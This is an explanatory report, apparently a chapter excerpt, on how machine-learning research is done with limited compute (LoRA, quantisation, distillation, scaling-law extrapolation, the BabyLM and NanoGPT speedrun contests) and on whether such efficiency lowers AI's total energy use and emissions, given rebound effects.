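Large models can be easier to correct than small ones. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), Ganguli, Askell and colleagues found that models with at least 22 billion parameters became less biased when told to avoid stereotypes, while smaller models benefited much less. An organisation that chooses a small model to avoid discrimination may therefore find the problem harder to fix.

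Misinformation is also common. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists in 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers that four popular assistants gave to questions about the news in 14 languages. About 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant problem, and 20 percent had major problems with accuracy. These assistants search the web before answering, so some of the errors may come from the search rather than the model.

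Early research suggested that bigger models were less truthful. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans tested models on 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. A model with 6 billion parameters was 17 percent less truthful than one with 125 million, apparently because it had learned the misconceptions better. On ordinary factual questions, larger models usually give more correct answers, but they don't always give fewer false ones.

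*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), by Wei, Karina and colleagues at OpenAI, shows why. They asked models 4,326 short factual questions selected to be hard for OpenAI's GPT-4. The table gives the results for two pairs of models. The companies don't disclose the models' sizes, but each sells the first model in its pair as the smaller and cheaper one. The last column is calculated from the others.

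| Model | Correct | No answer | Wrong | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | 90.5% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 39% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 39.6% | 36.9% | 39% |

In both pairs, the larger model was more reliable when it answered. But Claude 3 Haiku, one of the smaller models, gave the fewest wrong answers of the four because it declined to answer three-quarters of the questions. GPT-4o mini gave slightly more correct answers than Haiku but more than four times as many wrong ones. For someone who can't check the facts, a small model that often declines to answer may be safer than a larger one that almost always answers.

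## How machine-learning research is done with modest compute

Researchers with small budgets mainly train smaller models, use less data, run fewer trials or start from a model someone else has trained. These choices lower the computation per example (E), the dataset size (D) or the number of experiments (H) in the *Green AI* formula described earlier.

Savings in these quantities multiply. A group that halves the computation per example, uses a quarter of the data and tries five settings instead of 20 needs one thirty-second of the computation. Schwartz and colleagues call the formula a simplification because it leaves out the number of passes through the dataset and counts every setting as requiring the same amount of computation.

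### Judging papers on efficiency

Schwartz and colleagues classified 60 papers from three leading conferences by their main claimed contribution. For 75 to 90 percent of the papers, depending on the conference, that contribution was better accuracy. At the two conferences devoted mostly to experiments, it was better efficiency for only 10 percent of papers at one and 20 percent at the other. Schwartz and colleagues asked reviewers to accept efficiency as a contribution in its own right, and authors to publish a "price tag" for developing, training and running each model.

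Schwartz and colleagues recommended counting floating-point operations (FLOP) as a measure that is fair across laboratories. Carbon emissions depend on the local grid, and electricity use and running time depend on the chips. Parameter counts can also mislead, because a model with more parameters may need less computation. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, has more parameters than the later ResNet but needs far less computation. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a FLOP count leaves out memory, even though moving data in and out of memory also takes electricity.

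Comparisons are also unreliable when one design gets more tuning than another. DeepMind researchers tried 1,500 combinations of settings to show that an older kind of language model could still match the best of its day. A rival design tested with only ten combinations might do worse just because nobody had found its best settings. Schwartz and colleagues therefore ask authors to plot the best result expected from each amount of tuning, so that readers can compare designs with as much tuning as they can do themselves.

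*HyperMixer* (2022), which proposes an alternative to the Transformer that needs less compute, observes that most efficiency work reduces only E. It also calls a single figure for the whole product ambiguous, which seems right because such a figure doesn't show whether the saving came from a better model or from fewer trials.

### Predicting large models from small ones

A group that can't afford to train a large model can still estimate how a method would perform in one. It trains several small models with different amounts of compute, records each final loss and fits the power law given earlier, L = L∞ + A / C^α. To test the fit, it can leave out the largest of these models and see whether a curve fitted to the others predicts its loss.

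The example below compares a hypothetical new method with a standard one. It omits the floor term for simplicity, and the last row is a prediction.

| Compute, FLOP | H100-hours at 40% utilisation | Loss, standard method | Loss, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.7 | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| 10¹⁹ | 7 | 2.67 | 2.70 |
| 10²⁰ | 70 | 2.38 | 2.35 |
| 10²² | 7,000 | 1.89 | 1.78 |

A researcher who stopped at seven H100-hours would reject the new method. But its loss falls slightly faster (α is 0.06 instead of 0.05), so it is ahead at 70 hours and further ahead at 7,000. The six small runs take about 156 H100-hours, while running both methods at the largest size would take 14,000. Real results are messier. A gap of 0.03 can arise by chance, so careful groups repeat their runs from different random starting points.

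Contributors to nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source software for training small chat models, have to show that an improvement works for models with different numbers of layers, which guards against changes that help only one size of model. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* argues that researchers have derived most scaling trends on large clusters and rarely tested them on small hardware.

### Adapting an open-weight model

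Researchers can often download a model and adapt it instead of training one from scratch. A popular method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in 2021.

A language model consists largely of matrices, or grids of parameters. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million of them, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts them all. LoRA freezes this matrix, W, and adds the product of two thin ones:

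adapted matrix = W + B × A

B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is the same size as W but depends on only 65,536 adjustable numbers, 256 times fewer than W contains. The 8 is called the rank. A low rank limits how the product can change W, so the method works best when the new task needs only a fairly simple change to the model.

*Towards EnergyGPT* (2025), which adapts Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to the energy industry, uses rank 32 and changes one group of matrices in each layer. It trains about 10.5 million parameters, or 0.13 percent of the model's eight billion.

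Energy use falls far less than that, because every token still passes through the whole model. Of the six FLOP per parameter per token in Kaplan and colleagues' rule, training uses two to make the prediction, two to carry the error back through the layers and two to work out how to change each parameter. LoRA avoids only the last two, and only for the frozen parameters. For the matrix above, the computation falls by one-third, from 100.7 million FLOP per token to 67.5 million.

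Hu and colleagues measured a similar saving. On GPT-3, each GPU processed 32.5 tokens a second with ordinary fine-tuning and 43.1 with LoRA, so LoRA needed about 25 percent fewer GPU-hours for the same text.

McCoy, Wu and Butzin-Dozier (2025), in *AI Progress Should Be Measured by Capability-Per-Resource, Not Scale Alone*, also point out that training fewer parameters doesn't cut computation in proportion. They model the resources needed for fine-tuning as a fixed amount plus an amount that grows with the number of trained parameters. They show that if a few parameters account for most of the useful change, training only some of the model's parameters gives more improvement per unit of resources than training them all.

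In one example, they suggest that adjusting 20 percent of the parameters on 30 percent of the data could keep 72 percent of the performance with 6 percent of the computation. The 6 percent figure leaves out the computation that the fixed parameters still require. By the six-FLOP rule, the total would be about 22 percent of the original.

Training for longer can cancel out the saving. *Sustainable Federated Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2026) tested a system in which several machines train a shared model without pooling their data. Increasing training from 10 to 100 steps per round raised energy use six- to eightfold. The number of steps explained 85 to 91 percent of the variation in energy use and model size less than 10 percent, though the study varied the steps tenfold and the size less than threefold. Energy use also depended on the chip, and for the 100-step jobs it reached at least 6.9 kWh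 on Nvidia's A40 but stayed below 1.5 kWh on the A100.

LoRA's largest saving is in memory. Ordinary fine-tuning typically needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store its value, its gradient and running averages of past gradients. An eight-billion-parameter model therefore needs 128 GB, more than an 80 GB GPU can hold. LoRA freezes the original parameters, which then need only two bytes each, so the same model takes up about 16 GB and leaves room for intermediate results. A laboratory can therefore do on one GPU a job that would otherwise need several, even if it uses only a quarter less electricity per token. *Towards EnergyGPT* ran both kinds of fine-tuning on the same four A100s, so LoRA didn't reduce the number of GPUs in that project.

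Researchers who reuse a model also avoid having to pretrain one themselves. Their work still depends on the original pretraining, which for Llama 3.1 8B took 1.46 million GPU-hours, according to Meta.

### Storing numbers with less precision

Training software can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but they take less memory and recent chips can multiply them faster. An H100 multiplies 8-bit numbers at twice its 16-bit speed. *Frugal Machine Learning for Energy-efficient, and Resource-aware Artificial Intelligence* (Violos, Diamanti and colleagues, 2025) explains that rounding a model's numbers after training can make the model less accurate. Developers can limit this loss by including the rounding during training, so that the model adjusts to it.

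The gain for a whole run is much smaller than a factor of two, because only some of the work can use the lower precision. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists the time saved by each record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Switching one set of multiplications to 8 bits cut the training time by 0.6 percent, and switching another cut it by 1 percent. A bigger package of changes, which moved several more sets to 8 bits, saved 8.1 percent.

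A model that takes less memory doesn't necessarily use less electricity. QLoRA, a variant of LoRA, stores the frozen model in 4 bits per parameter, so an eight-billion-parameter model takes about 4 GB, small enough for a gaming PC. But the chip converts the numbers back to 16 bits before multiplying them, so it does at least as much arithmetic as before. *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (2025) compares these methods on one consumer card, an RTX 4060. It estimates energy by multiplying an assumed power by the running time, so its estimates don't reflect any savings from a method that makes the card draw less power.

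### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". For each example, the teacher gives a probability for every possible answer. Violos and colleagues explain that these probabilities carry information about how the answers relate to each other, which a single correct label lacks.

Sanh, Debut and colleagues reported in 2019 that their DistilBERT model was 40 percent smaller than Google's BERT and 60 percent faster to run, yet kept 97 percent of its score on a set of language tests. Training it took about 90 hours on eight GPUs, or 720 GPU-hours. They noted that Meta's RoBERTa had taken a day on 1,024 GPUs, or about 24,600 GPU-hours. The comparison overstates how much compute distillation saves, because RoBERTa is a bigger and better model and the 720 GPU-hours don't include training BERT, which DistilBERT learned to imitate.

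Distillation can take more computation than ordinary training. Suppose a student has one billion parameters and its teacher has eight billion. Training the student takes 6 billion FLOP per token, and running the teacher takes another 16 billion, so each token takes almost four times as much computation as training without a teacher. The method saves compute only if the student is trained on far fewer tokens, or if the group stores the teacher's outputs and uses them many times. It saves more once people use the student instead of the teacher.

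### Using less data and stopping weak runs

Some training examples add very little to what a model learns, so leaving them out can save compute without doing much harm. *Data-Centric Green AI* (2022) tested this on six simple algorithms for recognising spam text messages. Cutting the number of messages, or the number of features recorded about each, reduced energy use by up to 92 percent, often with little or no loss of accuracy. Filtering spam is a much easier test than training a language model, so the result may not carry over.

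Choosing the data also takes compute. If a group scores every document with a model as large as the one it plans to train, the scoring takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training on the best 30 percent adds 1.8, for a total of 3.8, compared with 6 for training on all the documents. The scoring therefore reduces the saving from 70 percent to 37 percent. McCoy and colleagues suggest using much smaller networks to estimate which examples are worth training on, which would recover most of the lost saving.

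Schwartz and colleagues also recommend stopping runs that are clearly doing badly. Suppose a group wants to compare 64 settings and a full run takes 16 GPU-hours. Running everything to the end takes 1,024. Instead, the group can:

1. train all 64 for one hour each (64 GPU-hours)
2. continue the best 16 for three more hours each (48)
3. finish the best four, which takes another 12 hours each (48)

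That comes to 160 GPU-hours, a saving of 84 percent. Stopping early can discard settings that start slowly but finish best, as often happens when the software makes smaller adjustments at each step. Hyperband, a method that Schwartz and colleagues cite, reduces this risk by repeating the process with different stopping times. Its inventors reported that it was more than ten times as fast as competing methods on some problems.

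McCoy and colleagues would apply a similar rule to a single long run, and stop it once further training brings too little improvement for the compute it uses. They point out that the last 200 billion tokens of training for Meta's first 65-billion-parameter Llama model took about 15 percent of the compute and lowered the loss by less than 0.01. Stopping there would probably suit a research experiment, though a company with millions of users might reasonably keep training for the small gain.

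### Three contests with fixed budgets

Several groups have turned tight budgets into contests or challenges with written rules, which makes their results easier to compare.

| Effort | What the rules fix | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Cramming (2022) | One GPU for one day | Model size and choice of text |
| BabyLM (2026 round) | Words of training text and number of passes through it | Computation and hardware |
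| NanoGPT speedrun (since 2024) | Eight H100s, the source of the text and a target loss | Model design and training method |

In terms of Schwartz and colleagues' formula, Cramming and the speedrun limit E × D or reward keeping it low, while BabyLM limits only D. None of them limits H, the number of experiments that contestants run before their final one.

In "Cramming" (2022), Geiping and Goldstein tested how good a language model they could train from scratch on one ordinary GPU in a day. Their rules barred the use of existing models at any stage, but didn't count text preparation towards the 24 hours. Their model came close to the performance of the original BERT, which Google had trained for four days on 16 of its own chips. Changing the network's shape made little difference because the loss depended mainly on how much computation went into training. This was early evidence that scaling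 trends also hold on small hardware. The most effective changes fitted more training steps into the day.

The **BabyLM** contest limits a model's training text to roughly the amount of language a child encounters. The main track allows 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear by age 13, and a smaller track allows 10 million. The 2026 round, the fourth, added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that a model may go through its text up to ten times, but that the rules don't limit FLOP.

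BabyLM entries still take little compute to train. Ten passes through 100 million words come to about 1.3 billion tokens, so training a model with 100 million parameters takes around half an H100-hour. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a report on a 2026 entry, says this lets small teams train a model from scratch and save copies of it at different stages of training. They can then study how it learned, which few people can do with a commercial model.

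After the first round, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who organise the contest, concluded that a model can learn robust rules of language from this much text, but that the successful models did not yet learn in a human-like way. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong relationship between the FLOP each team used and its average score, so teams with more hardware had an advantage even under the word limit.

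One of the strongest 2026 entries, *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026), also used a much larger language model, in this case to summarise the English text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. Edman and Fraser also made their own model bigger and had it read single characters instead of longer pieces of words. Together these changes raised the score by 11 points and put Qwenfant first in the multilingual track when they submitted it. The result is useful for people working on languages with little written text. But it is weaker evidence about learning from the amount of language a child encounters, since the model that wrote the training text had read vastly more.

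In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a model until its loss on a set of web pages falls to 3.28, which means it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 4 percent. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), which uses a version of the contest to test AI agents, states some of the rules. Contestants may not alter the training or validation text, and they must measure the loss on exactly 10,485,760 tokens.

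In May 2024 the run took 45 minutes. Contestants had reduced it to about three minutes by January 2025 and to 39.9 seconds by 2026. In October 2026 Brunborg reported a time of 6.702 seconds, which is 400 times as fast as the first run. The compute needed has fallen from six H100-hours to 0.015.

Most of the records since January 2025 took less than 3 percent off the time, by rewriting a calculation or adjusting a setting, but Brunborg's took off 83 percent. The computer's ordinary processors had been mostly idle, so Brunborg used them to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in a collection of 37 billion tokens. The model receives the most common continuations as extra input and learns how much weight to give them.

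Using a lookup table is clever and within the spirit of a race, but it makes the result harder to interpret. Some validation passages, including one from *Moby-Dick*, also appear a few times in the table. On a handful of these, a model without hints had a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while the record model's loss was 0.03 to 0.19. Brunborg says that most of the gain came from ordinary phrases. Either way, much of the record model's performance now comes from the table, so the record no longer measures only how fast a neural network learns, but the speed of the network and table together.

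The timing also excludes all the experiments behind a record. Prime Intellect, an AI company, set AI agents to work on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps. They used about 14,000 GPU-hours on some 10,000 runs and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2 percent. At 1.4 GPU-hours a run, people would have to repeat the improved run about half a million times to save as much compute as the agents used, though a method that also worked in a large model could save that much in a single run. The agents were good at testing settings and combining known methods but had few new ideas.

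Similar contests have spread to other kinds of model. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a single-GPU contest for models that make predictions from tables of data. The best time fell from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, an 81-fold improvement. The number of practice datasets fell 22-fold, so each one must also have taken about a quarter as long to process.

### What a thousand dollars can train

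Outside these contests, researchers can now do a surprising amount on a small budget. In January 2026, a nanochat run took 3.04 hours on eight GPUs to train a model that slightly outscored OpenAI's GPT-2, a leading model in 2019, on a collection of tests called CORE. The run would have used about 31 kWh, based on the power figures behind the Grok 4 estimate.

In *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, Vergnes (2026) describes training a model of 3.8 billion parameters while working alone in the evenings. After 43 hours on eight rented GPUs, the model scored 0.384 on the CORE benchmark, well above GPT-2's 0.2565. The $998 works out at $2.90 per GPU-hour for that run, so it seems to exclude the earlier debugging on a home computer. The model is still far behind commercial ones, but it is big enough for many experiments on how language models learn.

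### When small findings hold for large models

Some small-scale results carry over well to large models. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. In 2021 Yang, Hu and colleagues found a way to set up networks so that the best settings for a small model also suit a large one. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7 percent as much compute as the large run.

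The speedrun has also produced a well-known success in Muon, a new way to calculate how far to adjust each parameter, which was introduced in the third record. Moonshot AI later used Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, but first had to fix a problem in which some of the internal values of larger models grow out of control. Many of the contest's other ideas are hard for outsiders to find. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that contestants had published many of the 2025 improvements only in the project's code.

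Other gains get smaller as models grow. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned Muon and several other optimizers. The best of them trained models 1.4 times as fast as the standard method at 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A group that tested only the smaller size would have overestimated the speedup at the larger one.

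The most expensive known mistake in extrapolating from small models came from Kaplan and colleagues' study, which made scaling trends famous. Their results, based on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the work in 2022 with models of up to 16 billion parameters and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed a 280-billion-parameter model that had used about the same compute. By then several companies had already trained very large models on too little text. GPT-3, for example, was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Hoffmann and colleagues' model.

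Part of that error arose because Kaplan and colleagues left the parameters that convert tokens into numbers out of their count. These make up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one. Small experiments often go wrong because something that hardly matters in a large model can have a large effect in a small one.

### What researchers can't study with small models

Some behaviour appears only in larger models. In the study described earlier, Ganguli and colleagues found that models could reduce their own bias when asked, but mainly if they had at least 22 billion parameters. Experiments on a model with 100 million parameters would have suggested that such instructions don't work. Open-weight models let researchers test a large model without training it. But researchers can't rerun its pretraining with different data, so they often can't tell what caused the behaviour they find.

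The engineering problems of large training runs are also hard to reproduce at small scale. A run on thousands of chips has to keep going when hardware fails and keep every chip supplied with data, and researchers can't learn much about either problem with eight chips. Studying how models learn to reason through long reinforcement learning runs is expensive too, as the Olmo 3 accounts show.

Fewer questions need large models than it seems, though. For years developers reported sudden failures in large training runs that never occurred in small runs with the same settings. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Wortsman, Liu and colleagues produced two of these failures in small models by making larger adjustments at each training step. The remedies used in large models also worked in the small ones, so researchers can now study both problems with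 a small fraction of the compute.

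## Whether modest-compute research lowers total emissions

Suppose 1,000 research groups each keep a server with eight H100s busy all year. On the power assumptions Epoch AI used for Grok 4, each GPU and its share of the data centre draw about 1.28 kilowatts, so the groups together use

8,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × 1.28 kW ≈ 90 GWh

The groups' combined use, about 90 GWh a year, is under a third of the 310 GWh estimated for Grok 4's final training run. If every group halved its use, together they would save about 45 GWh a year, or 22,000 tonnes of CO2e if the electricity came from gas. That is about 15 percent of the electricity for one Grok 4 run, or 0.01 percent of what the world's data centres used in 2025.

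The estimate is probably high for 1,000 groups. Each group would spend $140,000 a year at about $2 per H100-hour, the rental price Epoch AI assumes. Many can't afford that, and real servers sit idle between experiments. But 1,000 is an arbitrary number, and 10,000 such groups would use 900 GWh, nearly three times as much as Grok 4's run. The calculation also assumes that the total falls by half when each study needs half the compute, which may not happen.

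### Replacing a larger study

How often a modest study has to replace a bigger one to lower emissions depends on how much smaller it is:

average change in energy = modest study − p × larger study

If a modest study needs 5 percent as much energy as a larger one, it lowers total emissions on average whenever there is more than a 5 percent chance that the researcher would otherwise have run the larger one. This threshold is low, which is a point in favour of very small studies.

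A small study lowers emissions only if it replaces a larger one that the researcher could have run. A university group with eight GPUs could not have trained Grok 4, so its small study replaces at most another eight-GPU study. Most of the people who could give up large experiments work at companies.

Some of the experiments AI companies run may be larger than they need to be. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements to pretraining that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible under a limit of eight H100 GPUs. Companies could not necessarily halve their research compute, however, because the other half may account for most of it. Barnett also found that, among innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year.

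A researcher who gives up a large experiment may not lower total emissions if chips are scarce, because another customer would rent the GPUs instead. Fernandez and colleagues point out that if Jevons' paradox holds and AI stays profitable, demand will grow to use all the resources that anyone can allocate to AI. Total emissions would then depend on how many chips and power plants companies can build.

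### Training that happened elsewhere

A group that adapts an open-weight model can report a tiny footprint because another organisation did the pretraining. Raza and colleagues estimate that adapting a Llama 3 model takes between one GPU-hour for a small LoRA adapter and 500 for full fine-tuning. Meta used 7.7 million GPU-hours to pretrain the two original Llama 3 models.

How much of that the group should count depends on the purpose of the count. An inventory has to divide the 7.7 million GPU-hours among everyone who uses the models. Dividing them equally among the 146 documented derivatives would give each about 53,000, more than a hundred times what the most compute-intensive adaptation used, but this overstates each derivative's share because it leaves out everyone who uses Llama 3 unmodified. If the group is deciding whether to run a study, it can leave out the pretraining, which has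 already happened, unless demand for derivatives encourages Meta to train another model. Nobody seems to have measured that effect.

In January 2026 Raza and colleagues proposed a voluntary system called Data and Impact Accounting to track these costs. Each model's page would record the hardware, training time, estimation method, water use, carbon intensity and the model it was built from. Software would fill in most of the fields automatically, and a public dashboard would add up the footprints of a family of models. Raza and colleagues want major open-source releases to include such reports by 2027.

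They also checked what developers had already disclosed about ten models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Developers reported GPU-hours and carbon emissions for four of the five original models, and energy use for one. For the five derivatives, developers named the parent model but gave no environmental figures.

The audit is a good reason to collect the data. Raza and colleagues also say that Llama 3's derivatives used 0.5 to 3 times as much compute as its original training, but this doesn't follow from their own numbers. If all 146 derivatives had taken 500 GPU-hours each, the total would be 73,000, or about 1 percent of the 7.7 million used in the original training. Reaching the low end of their range would take 7,700 full fine-tunes. There may be thousands of undocumented derivatives, but nobody can tell without the records that Raza and colleagues want.

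Relying on models that others trained also limits what modest-compute research can replace. If developers stopped pretraining large open-weight models, groups that adapt them would soon be working with outdated ones.

### The efficiency of small clusters

A study can use fewer calculations and still save little electricity if it runs on less efficient equipment. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) gives an average data-centre PUE of 1.58 for 2020, compared with about 1.10 for large cloud companies. At 1.58, the thousand groups would use 118 GWh instead of 90.

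Chips make a bigger difference. Patterson and colleagues estimate that processors designed for machine learning do two to five times as much work per unit of electricity as general-purpose ones. Suppose a group cuts its calculations to a third but moves from a modern cloud site to general-purpose processors in an average building. At the low end of the chip estimate, each calculation would use 2.9 times as much electricity, so the group would save almost no electricity overall.

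Most of the paper's authors worked at Google, which sells cloud computing, but their employer doesn't affect the physics. However, the comparison leaves out manufacturing. Keeping an old server for another two years avoids making a new one, and Morand and colleagues found that newer graphics cards take more energy and materials to produce. Some public clusters, such as Jean Zay in France, are also excellent.

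### How large the rebound could be

Extra use is harder to predict than the efficiency of a server. *The Coal Question*, Jevons's book of 1865, called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate economical use of fuel with lower consumption, in a passage that *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes. Economists today treat the size of the effect as something to measure. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) gives a common definition of direct rebound:

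R = energy used by the extra activity ÷ energy the improvement should have saved

If R is 0.4, extra activity cancels 40 percent of the saving. If R is 1, it cancels all of the saving, and if R is above 1, total consumption rises, which is called Jevons' paradox.

R depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is constant and a study's price falls in line with its compute, then

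new total = old total × f^(1 − e)

where f is the fraction of the old compute that each study now needs and e is the elasticity. Nobody has measured e for machine-learning research. The closest figures come from markets for cloud computing, which *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects. The table applies them to the thousand groups, who start at 90 GWh and halve the compute per study.

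| Elasticity | Market | New total, GWh | Saving lost (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Virtual machines, spot and on-demand | 64 | 41% |
| 0.63 | Virtual machines, lowest group average | 70 | 55% |
| 0.94 | Virtual machines, highest group average | 86 | 92% |
| 1.2 | Amazon's public cloud, 2013 | 103 | 130% |

On three of the four figures, the total still falls, but by less than the 45 GWh from a simple calculation. Only the oldest figure produces Jevons' paradox, in which the total rises, so efficiency in research is not bound to backfire.

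Many academics don't pay for compute by the hour, so a market elasticity may not describe their behavior. On a shared cluster with a permanent queue, R is close to 1 regardless of elasticity, because other jobs fill the time saved. R can't go much higher until the university buys more GPUs. For a group that has run out of ideas or time, R is close to 0, because the group won't use the compute it saves. AI agents could raise R for such groups, since they can run thousands of trials without waiting for a person to set up each one.

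Rebound also depends on the kind of efficiency gain. Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, of which electricity accounts for less than 14 cents. A data centre that halved its electricity use per GPU-hour could therefore cut its price by only about 3 percent, which would lead few people to run more, whereas a method that halves the GPU-hours a job needs also halves the job's price. Modest-compute methods therefore tend to cause more rebound than better cooling or more efficient chips at the same rental price, and switching to clean power causes hardly any.

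### Jevons' paradox beyond the laboratory

*From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) argues that researchers have focused too narrowly on AI's direct footprint. It distinguishes direct rebound from indirect rebound, where people spend the money they saved on something else, and from economy-wide rebound, where cheaper technology creates new industries or changes old ones.

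Indirect rebound could easily cancel a small laboratory's carbon saving. A group that halves its use of eight rented H100s saves about $70,000 and 22 tonnes of CO2e a year. If a return flight to a conference costs $1,500 and emits 1.5 tonnes, 15 extra return flights would cancel the carbon saving and use less than a third of the money saved. Patterson and colleagues estimate that flights to two large machine-learning conferences in 2019 emitted perhaps 10 to 100 times as much as training all the models in their paper.

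Luccioni and colleagues cite NVIDIA's GPU shipments as evidence of direct rebound. The company shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than the year before, although its chips had become more efficient. Rebound could explain the increase, but a simpler possible explanation is that ChatGPT had made AI popular and companies wanted more chips of any kind. Luccioni and colleagues accept that Jevons' paradox oversimplifies how efficiency, growth and behaviour affect one another, and that forecasts of runaway computer energy use in the early 2000s were wrong.

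Data on how people use finished models are just as ambiguous. *State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Overall demand responded little to price, but some cheap, fast models attracted so much extra use that the study reports "some evidence" of Jevons' paradox. Some of that use, however, may have moved from other models.

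*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that coding agents' average request grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, while the price for a given quality fell. The study could not determine how much of this growth was a rebound from lower prices, because people also give longer tasks to more capable models. Some of its estimates of the effect of price alone were slightly negative, and another was positive.

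### Training energy since 2013

The best evidence on trends in training comes from Morand and colleagues, who estimated the footprints of 234 notable models released between 2013 and 2025. Energy use, carbon emissions and metal depletion all rose exponentially. The slope of their fitted line implies that energy use grew about 37 percent a year, doubling roughly every 26 months. Chips became exponentially more efficient over the same period, but training on more efficient chips tended to use more energy because developers ran much larger jobs on them.

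Cleaner power would not have reversed the trend either. Morand and colleagues simulated the carbon intensity of electricity falling by 25 percent every year from 2019. By 2025, generating each kilowatt-hour would have emitted 82 percent less carbon, but the carbon footprint of new models still rose in the simulation.

Morand and colleagues say these results suggest a rebound effect or are consistent with one. That wording is about right, though in one heading they make the stronger claim that rebound is "prevalent in AI". To show that efficient chips caused the growth, they would need to know what developers would have done without those chips. Developers might have trained equally large models on worse chips, in which case the better chips saved a great deal of energy, or they might have given up, in which case the better chips made the growth possible. The observed trend is consistent with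 either possibility. Better chips and bigger budgets also arrived together as investors put more money into AI, so they could be correlated even if neither caused the other.

The data have other limits. Release date explains only 32 percent of the variation in energy use, because people kept training small models throughout the period. The database also selects for models that were influential or advanced the state of the art, so it provides little evidence about ordinary research. The estimates leave out the original training for the 30 models that developers adapted from earlier ones.

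The measure of software efficiency is the weakest part of the study. Morand and colleagues divide a model's training FLOP by its number of parameters and treat a lower result as more efficient. But for most designs this ratio reflects how much text the model was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model looks four times less efficient by this measure than the larger model it outperformed. The finding that software gains have not reduced FLOP per parameter is therefore poor evidence of rebound. The finding that energy use has risen doesn't depend on this measure.

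### The forecast of a plateau

Patterson and colleagues predicted in 2022 that the carbon footprint of training would level off during the decade and then shrink if the whole field adopted four practices: efficient model designs, chips built for machine learning, efficient cloud data centres and locations with clean power. They calculated that by 2021 a developer who combined all four could match the original 2017 Transformer with 83 times less energy and 747 times less carbon.

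According to rare internal data, machine learning used 10 to 15 percent of Google's electricity during one week of April in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021, with no upward trend. About two-fifths of that went to training. Worldwide, data centres' computing capacity grew by 550 percent between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by 6 percent. This is the best historical evidence that efficiency can keep up with demand.

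Google's total electricity use was rising, however, so machine learning's steady share of it was a growing amount of electricity, not a plateau. Patterson and colleagues accurately described this growth as comparable with Google's overall growth, but such growth supports the forecast less than the steady percentage seems to.

Since then, the totals have risen. Google used 15.4 TWh in 2020, so its shares imply that training used roughly 600 to 900 GWh that year. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's final training run alone used between a third and a half of that amount, about 240 times as much electricity as training GPT-3. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50 percent in 2025. As Luccioni and colleagues note, Google reported in 2024 that its emissions had risen by 48 percent since 2019, and attributed the rise mainly to data centres' energy use.

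The forecast isn't strictly refuted, because the decade has four years left and much of the industry ignored the advice. xAI, for example, powered Grok's training with gas turbines. Nobody publishes a worldwide total for training emissions, but they are very unlikely to have levelled off.

Patterson and colleagues were right that efficiency would keep improving. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites Google's claim that the energy needed for a median text prompt in its Gemini app fell 33-fold in a year. But Patterson and colleagues underestimated how much more computing people would want. They suggested that "everything has a budget", which encourages efficient use, but did not foresee how quickly the budgets would grow.

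### DeepSeek's efficient models

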